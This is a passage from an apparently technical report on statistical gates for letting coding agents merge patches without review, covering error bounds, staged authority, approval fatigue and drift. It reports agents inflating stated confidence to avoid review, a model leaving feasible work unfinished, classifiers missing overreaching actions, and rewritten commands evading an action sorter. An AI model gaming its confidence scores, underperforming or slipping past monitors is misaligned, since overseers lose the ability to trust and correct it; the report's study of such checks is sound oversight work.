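However, this limit is a share of all submissions, not just the accepted ones. At 0.70, wrong accepted patches are 2.4% of submissions but 4% of accepted patches. Feng and colleagues say that a limit of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions on average, but their formula limits harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes. If the agent carried out only a fifth of its proposals, up to 5% of the actions it carried out could be harmful.

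The proof behind conformal risk control assumes that the controlled quantity never decreases as the acceptance threshold loosens. The number of wrong accepted patches meets this condition, but the accepted-error rate might not, because a looser threshold can let in mostly correct patches and lower the rate.

The guarantee also applies to an average over many possible calibration samples. Suppose 100 teams each set up a gate with their own sample and a 2% limit on the same error measure. With Learn-then-Test at 95% confidence, on average no more than five would have a true error rate over 2%. With a guarantee on the average, 60 teams could have a rate of 1% and 40 could have a rate of 3.5%, since the mean is still 2%. A team with a single gate usually needs the high-probability guarantee. It also needs to check which guarantee a paper provides, because the names aren't consistent. Kotte calls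 the method in his paper conformal risk control, but its guarantee holds with high probability.

### What selective prediction has achieved

In *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, Jeong, Kim and Park (2026) let models decline programming problems when their answers are likely to be wrong. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a small model to judge whether agents completed their tasks, so that people have fewer records to read. The table compares both papers' main results with those of Alves and Vermeersch, who studied question answering.

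| Study | Work | Automatic decision | Error limit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | Programming problems | Accept an answer | 30%, with 90% confidence | 34% |
| Gan and colleagues | Tool use | Reject a failed run | 10%, with 95% confidence | 30% |
| Gan and colleagues | Web tasks | Reject a failed run | 10%, with 95% confidence | 59% |
| Gan and colleagues | Code repair | Reject a failed run | 10%, with 95% confidence | 0% |
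| Alves and Vermeersch | Questions, mostly on a given text | Accept an answer | 5%, with no guarantee | 62% |

Jeong and colleagues tested GPT-4o on APPS, a collection of short programming problems. They created at least 600 tests per problem by running reference solutions on automatically varied inputs. They scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. Selection reduced the error rate from 43% of all answers to 22% of accepted answers, well within the limit.

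A 30% error limit is far too loose for merging code without review. The experiment also counted answers as correct when they passed as few as 65% of the generated tests. It shows that the statistical method can work on code, but not that the method can certify patches at a useful error rate.

When the data set is small, the method can accept far fewer answers than the error limit allows. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, 21% of GPT-4o's answers were wrong, so accepting all of them would have met the 30% limit. The method still accepted only 16% on average, probably because there were too few examples to confirm that accepting more would keep the error rate within the limit.

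Using test results in the score may help. Jeong and colleagues combined the model's probabilities with the share of held-back tests that each answer passed. On basic Python problems, this cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rate from 49% to 14.5%, with 58% coverage and an error limit of 25%. The model is old, but a coding team could build a similar score from tests that the agent can't see.

Gan and colleagues got positive results for automatically rejecting failures, but found that automatic acceptance rarely met practical error limits. Rejecting failures is much less risky than accepting patches, because a wrong rejection throws away good work, while a wrong acceptance can put a fault into the product. On the tool-use tasks, automatic rejection would save about 30 hours of review per 1,000 runs if each review takes six minutes.

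Alves and Vermeersch's test is the closest to a merge decision, but it contained no code. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the internal state of Gemma 2, a small language model, whether the model's answer was correct. The model answered 81% of the questions correctly. With a threshold of 0.53 on the classifier's score, the gate accepted 62.1% of the answers, and 95% of those were correct. People would review the rest, of which 43% were wrong, so the classifier selected answers for review fairly well.

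The 95% is an observed accuracy with no allowance for sampling error. The gate accepted about 6,650 answers with an observed error rate of 5%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would be about 5.5% even if the threshold had been fixed in advance. On question sets that the classifier hadn't trained on, coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even with a new threshold chosen for those answers. A change in the mix of tasks can therefore make an old threshold unsafe and reduce how much work a new one can accept.

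### When no useful certificate is possible

Coverage has a ceiling that no statistical method can raise. Let *w* be the share of incoming patches that are wrong and *L* the limit on the accepted-error rate. A perfect score would send only wrong patches to people, and would let through just enough wrong ones to reach the limit. If *w* is greater than *L*, the smallest possible share sent to people is

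(*w* − *L*) / (1 − *L*).

If 30% of patches are wrong and at most 2% of those accepted without review may be wrong, people have to review at least 28.6% of all patches. If half are wrong, they have to review at least 49%. A team can estimate this minimum from a few hundred labelled patches before it builds a gate.

Coverage with real scores is well below the ceiling. Alves and Vermeersch accepted 62% of their answers, but could have accepted about 85% with a perfect score. Jeong and colleagues' GPT-4o result had a coverage of 34%, and its ceiling was about 81%. The gap is partly because their method leaves a margin for uncertainty.

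Kotte tried to certify answers to factual and multiple-choice questions, along with names and data fields extracted from text, but not code. With error limits of up to 20%, the most successful method certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data set, score and limit. The simplest method certified 51, so better statistics helped, but most combinations still couldn't be certified because the models were wrong too often or the scores didn't separate good answers from bad ones well enough.

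In Gan and colleagues' code-repair experiment, hidden tests decided whether each of 899 repair attempts had succeeded, but the results didn't appear in the records that the judge read. Given one success and one failure, the untrained judge scored the success higher only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Training raised this to at most 65%, and the method still certified nothing. More labelled runs wouldn't help, because the score contains too little information. The judge would need other evidence, such as the results of running the code.

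Rescaling the score wouldn't help either. Gan and colleagues prove that certified coverage depends only on how the score ranks the runs. Making a model's stated confidence match its actual success rate can make the numbers easier to read, but it doesn't change the ranking.

### Several attempts at the same task

The binomial bounds assume that errors are independent, but agents often make several attempts at each task, and those attempts tend to succeed or fail together because some tasks are harder than others. Ten attempts at one easy task provide much less evidence than one attempt at each of ten different tasks.

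The correlation *r* between attempts at the same task ranged from 0.25 to 0.81 in six of the seven collections that Gan and colleagues studied. With *m* attempts per task, a sample is worth roughly as much as an independent sample of its size divided by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Suppose the 400 audited patches came from five attempts at each of 80 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 3, so the audit is equivalent to about 133 independent patches. The same observed error rate is then one error in 133, and the upper bound rises from 1.9% to about 3.5%, so the audit would fail the 2% limit.

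Gan and colleagues found a real case of the standard bound failing on a set of web tasks. The bound certified 98% coverage with an error limit of 20%. When they repeatedly drew new samples of tasks from the data, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the samples, although the bound should have kept this to at most 5%. This happened in only one collection, and they couldn't reproduce it in simulations, so correlation doesn't always make the bound fail this often.

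Auditing one patch per task is the safest solution, but when Gan and colleagues kept only one run per task, they could certify nothing in any of the seven collections. They developed TaskBoot as a compromise. It repeatedly draws whole tasks at random, with replacement, recalculates the error rate each time and requires nearly all of the results to be under the limit. In their simulations, TaskBoot accepted work with a true error rate above the limit in at most 1% of trials, even with only 20 tasks.

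When a sample contains no errors, every new sample TaskBoot draws from it is also free of errors, so the estimated bound is zero however small the original sample. On a second code-repair collection, with 21 runs of seven tasks, TaskBoot certified 62% coverage (13 runs) at a 10% limit. Thirteen independent runs without errors would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 20.6%. Gan and colleagues discount this result because it involves too few tasks, but a team using TaskBoot should also apply the zero-failure formula as a minimum requirement.

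### Mistakes in the audit

The bounds account for luck in choosing which patches to audit, but not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers recognise only three-quarters of wrong patches, the 1.9% bound from the audit of 400 covers only the errors they can recognise. The bound on all errors is 1.9% divided by 0.75, or about 2.6%, which exceeds the 2% limit.

False alarms raise the measured error rate. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct patches, they will report about four errors in an audit of 400 even when every patch is right, which is enough to fail a 2% limit. Reviewers' own error rate therefore has to be well below the limit they are checking. That is a demanding standard, given that Shen and colleagues changed 11 of 90 labels on a second look.

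A second reviewer should check every patch that the first reviewer marks as wrong and a random sample of those marked correct. The team can also add some known-wrong patches to the audit, without telling the reviewers which they are, and count how many the reviewers miss. It has to leave these added patches out of the 400 when it calculates the accepted-error rate.

Patches that reviewers can't decide about have to stay in the calculation. Dropping them would understate the error rate if difficult patches are more likely to be wrong. Counting one undecided patch as an error would raise the total to four errors and the bound to 2.3%.

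### Scores that an agent can inflate

A team can use the agent's own confidence as the score. Overconfidence doesn't automatically invalidate the bound, because the bound depends on the errors found in the audit, not on whether the agent's stated confidence is accurate. But the bound may no longer hold if the way the agent reports confidence changes after the team has set the threshold.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that rewarding an agent for acting alone can encourage it to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose training penalises an agent by the square of the gap between its stated confidence and its true chance of success, but adds a bonus of 0.04 when it reports at least 90% confidence and so avoids review. An agent with an 80% chance of success loses 0.01 by reporting 90% but gains 0.04. Exaggerating increases the agent's reward whenever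 its true chance is between 70% and 90%, so patches across that range would all arrive with a reported confidence of 90%.

Lovén and colleagues found this kind of inflation in 540 experimental set-ups, in which they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. They replicated the finding with two more families of open models. The experiments selected among a model's answers rather than training it, so they don't show how much inflation to expect from a commercial coding agent.

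Self-reported confidence may be a poor score even without such an incentive. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, the model's stated confidence took only eight different values across 10,705 answers, and the accepted answers were less than 90% accurate at every threshold. The model and the task were much simpler than a modern coding agent and its work. But a larger model would have the same incentive to exaggerate its confidence if its training rewarded it for avoiding review.

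A separate verifier should therefore produce the score, and training shouldn't reward the agent for high scores. Even then, a patch could contain text that influences a reviewing model, or the agent could learn which features raise the verifier's score. The team should audit patches that the current agent produced while the gate was operating, because older patches don't reflect how the agent has adapted to the gate.

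## Expanding an agent's authority in stages

A team can't audit what an agent does under a live gate until the gate is on. The team can limit the risk by giving the agent a little authority at first, measuring the results, and adding more authority only if the results are good enough.

Suppose a large repository receives 60 dependency updates a week. A dependency is a package of outside code that a project relies on, and updating it sometimes involves small changes to the project's own code. Forty are minor updates to tools that developers use only for testing. The other 20 affect code that customers run, including the package that handles logins.

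### Four stages for dependency updates

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time and keeping a separate record for each class, because hundreds of clean service restarts don't show that an agent can replace credentials safely. The 40 test-tool updates are one such class. The table gives possible rules for each stage. The limits are illustrative, not values that a study has found to be safe.

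| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Accepted-error limit | False acceptance limit | Minimum coverage | Step back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record only | The verifier handles known good and bad updates correctly | None | None | None | Not applicable |
| 2. Act after approval | At most 2 errors in 61 accepted updates; at most 5 of 50 known faults accepted | 10% | 20% | 30%, estimated | 5 of the latest 50 accepted updates are wrong |
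| 3. Test tools unattended | A sequential test; at most 12 of 200 known faults accepted | 2% | 10% | 30% | 3 of the first 79 audited updates are wrong, or one error is serious |
| 4. Minor updates to customer code unattended | A new sequential test; at most 4 of 200 known faults accepted | 1% | 5% | 30% | 3 of the first 157 audited updates are wrong, or one error is serious |

In stage 1, people keep making the updates themselves. The agent prepares its own version of each one, and the team records that version and the verifier's verdict without acting on either. Reviewers then judge the agent's versions without seeing the verdicts. Suppose they judge 8% of the versions wrong, and the verifier accepted 80% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Coverage would be 74%, with an accepted-error rate of about 0.5%.

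The minimum coverage depends on how much time the gate saves. Reviewing 40 updates a week at ten minutes each takes 400 minutes. If audits and maintenance take 120 minutes a week, the gate breaks even at 30% coverage and saves about three hours a week at 74%. With only ten updates a week, it would take more time than it saves, even at full coverage.

The limit on false acceptance protects against a rise in the share of incoming updates that are wrong. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong updates and 80% of correct ones, that share can rise from 8% to 14% before the accepted-error rate reaches 2%.

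In stage 2, the agent acts only after a person approves. Before this stage begins, the team should test the approval step by rejecting some updates and confirming that none take effect. Jarmak audited an approval queue she had designed and found scripts that could bypass it, some because they kept running when a required component was missing.

In stage 3, the agent merges test-tool updates without approval, and people audit a random sample afterwards. Stage 4 adds a second class of updates, for which the agent has to earn authority separately. The example verifier accepts about 5% of wrong updates, so it would probably fail the 5% limit for stage 4 and need better tests first. Updates to the login package always need approval.

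The team also has to keep other actions out of the approved class. Taneja and Weber built a program that sorts an agent's commands into classes by their likely consequences. When they rewrote risky commands in eight kinds of equivalent form, the program recognised 52% of them on average. It recognised none of those that downloaded a file and ran it in separate commands. For dependency updates, a simple rule is to have a person review any action that changes files outside an approved list.

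### Checking after every task

A team eager to reach stage 3 may recalculate the ordinary 95% bound after every audited update and move on as soon as the bound falls below 2%. Within 400 updates, the bound can first do so at four points, the earliest after 149 updates with no errors and the latest after 386 with three. Because the agent can pass at any of these points, one with a true error rate of exactly 2% has about an 11% chance of passing, not 5%, and that chance keeps rising if the team continues past 400 updates.

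Restarting the count after each error is much worse. Taneja and Weber propose requiring 149 clean approvals in a row for changes such as dependency updates, with the count returning to zero after a rejection. They calculate that this takes 965 approvals on average and present that as the amount of review the rule requires, but the figure is for an agent that is wrong 2% of the time, which the rule should keep out. That agent has about a 65% chance of passing within 1,000 tasks and is certain to pass eventually. An agent with a 0.5% error rate needs about 222 tasks on average.

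A sequential test allows the team to check after every task. The likelihood-ratio version compares how probable the results are under two error rates, the 2% that the team wants to exclude and the 0.5% that it expects. The ratio starts at 1 and changes after each task:

- after a correct update, multiply by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015
- after a wrong update, multiply by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25.

The agent passes when the ratio reaches 20, which is one divided by the 5% chance of a mistaken pass.

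If the true error rate is 2%, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler gains about 1.5% of the stake 98% of the time and loses 75% of it 2% of the time, so the average change is zero. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however often the gambler checks and whenever the game stops. If the error rate is above 2%, the game is unfavourable and the chance is lower.

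| Errors found | Fixed test, size chosen in advance | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 198 |
| 1 | 236 | 290 |
| 2 | 313 | 382 |
| 3 | 386 | 475 |

Being able to check the sequential test at any time requires 49 more updates if none is wrong, but one error doesn't end the test. If the team stops after 400 updates when the agent hasn't passed, a good agent with a true error rate of 0.5% passes about 74% of the time and needs about 297 updates on average. A fixed audit of 400 updates that allows three errors passes the same agent 86% of the time but always needs all 400.

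The test works poorly if the agent is only a little better than the limit. With a true error rate of 1%, the test would need about 2,500 updates on average, and above roughly 1.1% the ratio tends to fall. A team that expects results in that range needs a better agent or verifier, or a looser limit.

The team also has to decide when an update counts as correct. An update may pass its tests and break something a week later, so the team could wait 14 days before counting each one and treat any it has to revert in that time as wrong. The agent, verifier and class of work should stay the same throughout the test.

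The step-back rules for stages 3 and 4 use the same test in reverse, so a wrong update raises the ratio and a correct one lowers it. In stage 3, three errors in the first 79 audited updates or four in the first 171 bring the ratio to 20. An agent whose true error rate stays at 0.5% has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering this rule.

### What a clean approval record measures

The most serious objection to counting approvals is that the count depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. If a reviewer corrects every update before approving it, an agent that is always wrong gets a 100% approval rate. A reviewer who approves everything without looking also makes the agent seem more reliable than it is.

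Jarmak recommends recording what reviewers approve and what they change, along with proposals that they rejected or that expired. She cites a practitioner's suggestion, unsupported by measurements, to widen an agent's authority once reviewers approve about 95% of its proposals unmodified. Recording modifications reveals the faults that reviewers fix, but not those they miss.

Reviewers can miss most faults when they are asked for approval often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Hyrax reports that testers blocked a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

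At a detection rate of 13.6%, approval counts would mean almost nothing. An agent that was wrong 2% of the time would have a 67% chance of receiving 149 clean approvals in a row, instead of the intended 5%. This example is extreme because people usually examine a code change more carefully than a permission prompt. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they pay more attention to larger decisions.

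A blind audit measures the agent's own work. The team saves each update as the agent submitted it, and a second reviewer judges that version without knowing the verifier's verdict, the first reviewer's decision or whether a person or an agent wrote it. If the first reviewer had to fix a fault, the original counts as wrong.

The team should also mix in updates known to be wrong, called seeded faults, to see how many the reviewers miss. These can be past updates that broke the project or good updates that someone has deliberately damaged, and they should be as hard to spot as the agent's own mistakes. A separate block has to stop a seeded fault from merging if a reviewer approves it. The same faults can test the verifier, in a copy that can't merge anything.

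At ten minutes each, 198 blind audits take 33 hours and 400 take 67. Stage 3 saves about three hours a week in the example, so the team would need roughly 11 to 23 weeks to recover that time. The team can do fewer new audits by counting Stage 1 updates that reviewers have already judged blind towards the sequential test, if the agent and verifier haven't changed. These updates can count because nobody corrects the agent's work in that stage.

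### Replacing the agent during the rollout

The team will probably want to improve the agent's prompt or tools before the rollout ends. A common rule is to keep any change that raises the score on a small test set, but if the team tries enough changes, some will raise the score by luck.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a sequential test to decide whether a new version of an agent should replace the old one. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and the test ignores tasks that both pass or both fail. It tracks a ratio that starts at 1, rises by half whenever only the new version succeeds, and falls by half whenever only the old one does. The new version replaces the old one if the ratio reaches 20, as it would after eight wins in a row or ten wins and one loss.

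In experiments with no real improvement available, the common rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate test, 72 to 100% of those changes showed no benefit, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE adopted fewer than one change per run. When one real improvement was available, PACE adopted only that change in all five runs with each of two models.

These results are encouraging, but the experiments were very different from a test of coding agents. The models were small (0.5 to 3 billion parameters), the tasks were school mathematics and science questions, and only the prompts were changed. A fixed-size paired test also adopted only the real improvement, so most of the benefit may have come from requiring evidence at all, not from testing sequentially. The 5% error allowance applies to each new version separately, so mistaken adoptions can still add up.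 A version that beats its predecessor may still be wrong more than 2% of the time.

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for agents that modify themselves. It tests each new version on fresh tasks and requires a minimum improvement on a chosen goal without much loss in other abilities. It also compares the automatic evaluator with a more trusted one and corrects for any bias the automatic evaluator has towards the new version.

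Lonkar has tested this only in simulation, with 3,000 campaigns of ten candidate versions for each condition. The procedure never accepted a harmful version. But with 5,000 audited tasks per measure and as many evaluator checks, it accepted only 52.6 to 76.2% of the beneficial versions, depending on the evaluator's bias. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all the beneficial versions. At 40 updates a week, even 5,000 audits would take more than two years.

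Part of this loss of power comes from the method's caution, since its bounds allow for any pattern of scores and it divides the error allowance among an unlimited number of future versions. A sequential test of a simple error rate needs far less data. The simulation is stronger evidence for checking the evaluator. When the evaluator greatly overrated new versions and the procedure didn't correct for it, at least one harmful version got through in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns.

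Lonkar also recommends setting a stop condition in advance and trying an accepted version on a limited share of real work before adopting it fully. The version shouldn't be able to modify itself during the trial. Restoring the old version won't undo everything the new one did, such as sending a message to a customer.

### Weighing errors by their consequences

The limit for each class should depend on how much harm an error would do. A simple measure is

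expected loss per accepted update = accepted-error rate × cost of an error.

If a faulty test tool takes one hour to fix, a 2% limit allows an expected loss of 0.02 hours, or just over a minute, per update. If a fault in customer code takes two hours to fix, the same expected loss implies a 1% limit. If a login failure takes 200 hours, the limit is 0.01%, which would take almost 30,000 clean updates to establish even with a fixed test. A clean record therefore can't justify unattended updates to the login package. Taneja and Weber always require approval for 13 of their 33 action classes, including deployments and changes to secrets. Their tool implements this rule, but it still lets all other classes run unattended after ten clean approvals, not the higher numbers they propose.

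*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides how closely to check each action by estimating how likely it is to fail, how much harm a failure would cause and whether the action is reversible. The system then runs the action directly, verifies it, tries it in an isolated environment or asks a person.

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL only in simulation, on sequences of 20 actions. With the same amount of computing, 7.02% of sequences had a harmful side effect under CASEL, compared with 14.75% when the system considered only the chance of failure. The rate was 15.53% when the system could only verify actions, without matching the check to how reversible they were. A simpler rule that multiplied the chance of failure by the harm had a slightly lower rate than CASEL, 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL.

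These results depend on the assumption that human approval prevents 96% of failures. In Hyrax's account, testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the size of CASEL's benefit, and possibly on the ranking of rules that rely heavily on approval.

Combining every risk in a single score can also let good results hide a serious problem. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compares a weighted score with mandatory checks, any of which can block an action. On made-up coding cases, a score with example weights from published documentation allowed 56 of 63 actions that it should have blocked. Mandatory checks make a policy easier to enforce, but they did no better than a score with well-chosen weights. On new cases written by another company's model, both allowed 35 of 79 faulty actions because neither had a check for those faults.

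### What an undetected error costs later work

The harm from an error includes its effect on any work that builds on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured this effect with 280 chains of 20 coding requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten agents worked through each chain without learning whether their earlier work was correct. Hidden tests checked the code after every request.

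The agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time but 51% of the chains. Most of that gap could arise even if errors didn't spread, because an agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 20 unrelated requests has only a 36% chance of completing them all. The 51% is higher because a chain counts as completed if its final code passes, even if the agent made a mistake earlier and repaired it.

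Better evidence comes from giving agents the same request on different versions of the code. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the previous request had left an undetected error than when they started from the human developers' code. They did nearly as well starting from agent-written code as from human code if the agent-written code had passed the tests. If ten later changes built on a faulty one and the failure rate rose by the same amount for each, the original error would cause about one or two more failures.

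The damage was partly avoidable. Telling the agents only that verification had failed, and allowing one repair after each failed request, raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. A successful repair removed the penalty for the next request. But the failure signal came from hidden tests that a real team wouldn't have, and the repair attempts broke working features in an additional 3 to 9% of chains.

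Review by another model was a poor substitute for those tests. Of ten models that reviewed finished work, seven accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones.

Audits should therefore happen before much other work depends on the result. In the example, the team could limit how many unaudited updates build on one another, or run the full test suite before each new batch. Cuadron and Gupta did not study dependency updates specifically. Many of these updates don't depend on one another, so the penalty may be smaller.

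### What companies do in practice

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode in stages, but by type of customer rather than class of action. *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a research preview for Team customers, with Enterprise and API users to follow. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). According to Hyrax, Enterprise customers still have to opt in.

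gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's published error rates for the classifier that checks each action in auto mode. On 10,000 real tool calls, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. With only 52 real cases, the 95% interval around the 17% miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%.

The second step of the check cut the share of calls wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of artificial data-theft attempts that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%. Anthropic accepted a higher rate of dangerous actions in exchange for greater coverage.

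Auto mode may still be safer than asking people to approve every command. In the comparison Hyrax describes, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. Anthropic, which sells the product, has an interest in this result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a false-negative rate of 81% in a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Those scenarios were much harder than typical work, and neither result gives a good estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

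Usage figures are weak evidence of whether auto mode makes the right decisions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its sessions and treats this as evidence that the classifier is working, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. Anthropic also says that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests, but this doesn't measure the quality of their code. And since the classifier looks for dangerous actions, allowing an ordinary bug doesn't count as a mistake by its standard.

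Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes agents that make changes across thousands of software components. Each agent can edit code and run checks, but other software pushes the code and communicates with users. Automatic checks build and test each change before the agent can open a pull request. A language model then compares the change with the original request, mainly to catch work that nobody asked for.

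That model rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects its work in about half of those, so roughly one session in eight is rejected and not successfully corrected. Spotify hadn't yet formally evaluated the model when it published these figures. The company considers wrong changes that pass every automatic test the most serious failure, because they are hard to spot in review, but it doesn't say how often they occur.

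Stripe's agents produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week, and people still review them, according to an InfoQ report that Jarmak cites. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 217 hours a week. The report doesn't cover how thorough the reviews are or how many faults they miss. Stripe's experience therefore shows that agents can work at this scale with human approval, but not how much protection the approval provides.

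## Drift after the gate has been passed

An audit measures the agent, the verifier and the work as they were at the time of sampling. Drift is any later change that makes those measurements unrepresentative. Some changes are the team's own, such as a new prompt. Others come from the model's provider or from attackers, and the team may learn of them late or never.

### What can change

A model can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or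 obvious syntax errors into code.

About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. One team could therefore have had a noticeably worse agent than the one it tested, while other teams saw no change. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company began investigating only after user complaints had built up.

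Providers also change models on purpose. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), Anthropic applied hidden safeguards to some requests during the first two days of its Fable 5 model in June 2026. They affected about 0.03% of traffic, all from requests related to building advanced language models. Anthropic has since called this a mistake. The same report says that in repeated programming tests, the newer Mythos 5.2 left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

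The harness can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a later decline to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
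- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had tested the last change for several weeks without seeing a decline. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. If that means the agent's pass rate fell from 80% to 77%, an evaluator comparing two separate runs needs about 2,300 tasks in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few teams have a suite that large. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff were using different builds from its customers, so their daily use didn't reveal the faults.

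Packages and test environments change as well. SWE-bench-Live needs old packages to keep old code working. An update can also break a verifier, so that it rejects correct patches or skips a test that used to catch wrong ones. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists new tool versions and interfaces among the main kinds of drift that researchers monitor, along with changes in workload and in the information an agent remembers or retrieves.

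Attackers respond to the defences they meet. Elad Meged, for example, used each of Anthropic's fixes to its GitHub workflow to decide where to look next. A security score can therefore become outdated even if the team changes nothing.

### The same verifier with worse patches

A change in the mix of tasks is easy to overlook because every component works as before. Suppose the verifier in the original table of patches still accepts 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones, but the agent starts working on harder tasks.

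| Share of submitted patches that are correct | Accepted per 1,000 | Wrong patches accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 660 | 30 | 95.5% |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 90.0% |
| 30% | 340 | 70 | 79.4% |

If the team had audited 400 accepted patches before the change and found 18 wrong, its 95% upper bound on the accepted-error rate would have been about 6.6%. The true rate is now 20.6%, more than three times that. The bound's 5% chance of error accounts for chance in which 400 patches were sampled, not for a later change in the work. A larger audit before the change wouldn't have helped, because it would only have estimated the old error rate more precisely.

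The bound on the false acceptance rate still holds if the new wrong patches are as easy to catch as the old ones. In that case, the team can detect the change without judging a single patch, because coverage has fallen from 66% to 34%. If the verifier accepts a share *a* of correct patches and *f* of wrong ones, and coverage is *A*, the share of wrong patches is

*w* = (*a* − *A*) / (*a* − *f*).

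With coverage of 34%, this gives 0.56/0.8, or 70%.

Harder tasks may also produce wrong patches that are harder to catch. Suppose the false acceptance rate rises to 30% at the same time. Coverage is then 48%, and a team that still assumed a 10% rate would estimate a precision of 89% when the true precision was 56%. A fall in coverage is a good reason to investigate, but it can't replace an audit.

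A small group of difficult tasks can cause the same problem. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulates a system that fails on 15% of difficult tasks and 2% of the rest. The system passed a 400-task audit 85% of the time when difficult tasks made up 1% of the work, but only 4% of the time when they made up 20%. A system that fairly passed the gate under the first mix would therefore probably fail it under the second. A separate guarantee for difficult tasks requires auditing 312 of them. If they make up 1% of the work, a team sampling at random would have to audit about 31,200 tasks to find that many, so it should sample rare but important work separately.

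### Thresholds that allow for change

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose an acceptance threshold. Their usual guarantees assume that new tasks come from the same mix as the examples. Weighted conformal methods relax this assumption by weighting each old example by the ratio of how common its kind is now to how common it was before.

In the example, correct patches get a weight of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and wrong ones get 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Of the patches the verifier accepted, the 630 correct ones then count as 270 and the 30 wrong ones as 70. The reweighted precision is 270/340, or 79.4%, which exactly matches the new precision.

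The difficulty is finding the weights. The team doesn't know the new share of correct patches, so in practice it would weight by something visible, such as the repository or the number of files changed. It would also have to assume that errors are as common as before within each kind of task, which may be false if the model has changed. Unequal weights make the sample less informative too. By a standard approximation, its effective size is

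(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

After weighting, the 1,000 labelled patches have an effective sample size of about 568. If the agent has never attempted a kind of task, there are no old examples of it to weight.

Adaptive conformal methods don't need weights, because they adjust the threshold as results arrive. Suppose patches get scores from 0 to 1 and the limit on wrong accepted patches is 2% of submissions. The threshold starts at 0.5. Each wrong accepted patch raises it by 0.049, and every other submission lowers it by 0.001. While the threshold is above 1, the gate accepts nothing, so the threshold can never exceed 1.049. The number of wrong accepted patches can therefore exceed 2% of submissions by at most 0.549/0.05, or about 11, however the agent or the work changes. In 1,000 submissions, that is at most 31.

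This guarantee is very general, but it requires someone to find out quickly whether each accepted patch was correct, which is most of the work the gate was meant to save. The limit also applies to wrong patches as a share of all submissions, not of accepted ones. If the gate accepted 340 of the 1,000 submissions, 31 wrong patches would be 3.1% of submissions but 9% of accepted patches. And since the threshold keeps falling while results are good, a burst of errors can follow a long run of good results.

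*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents algorithms meant to reduce reviewing by selecting which decisions an expert should check. They keep the share of errors that escape checking below a limit, without assuming that new cases resemble old ones. But this limit is much like a limit on false acceptance. In the example, the false acceptance rate stayed at 10% while precision fell to 79.4%, so a team that cares about merged code would need a separate limit on the accepted-error rate.

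### How many audits it takes to notice

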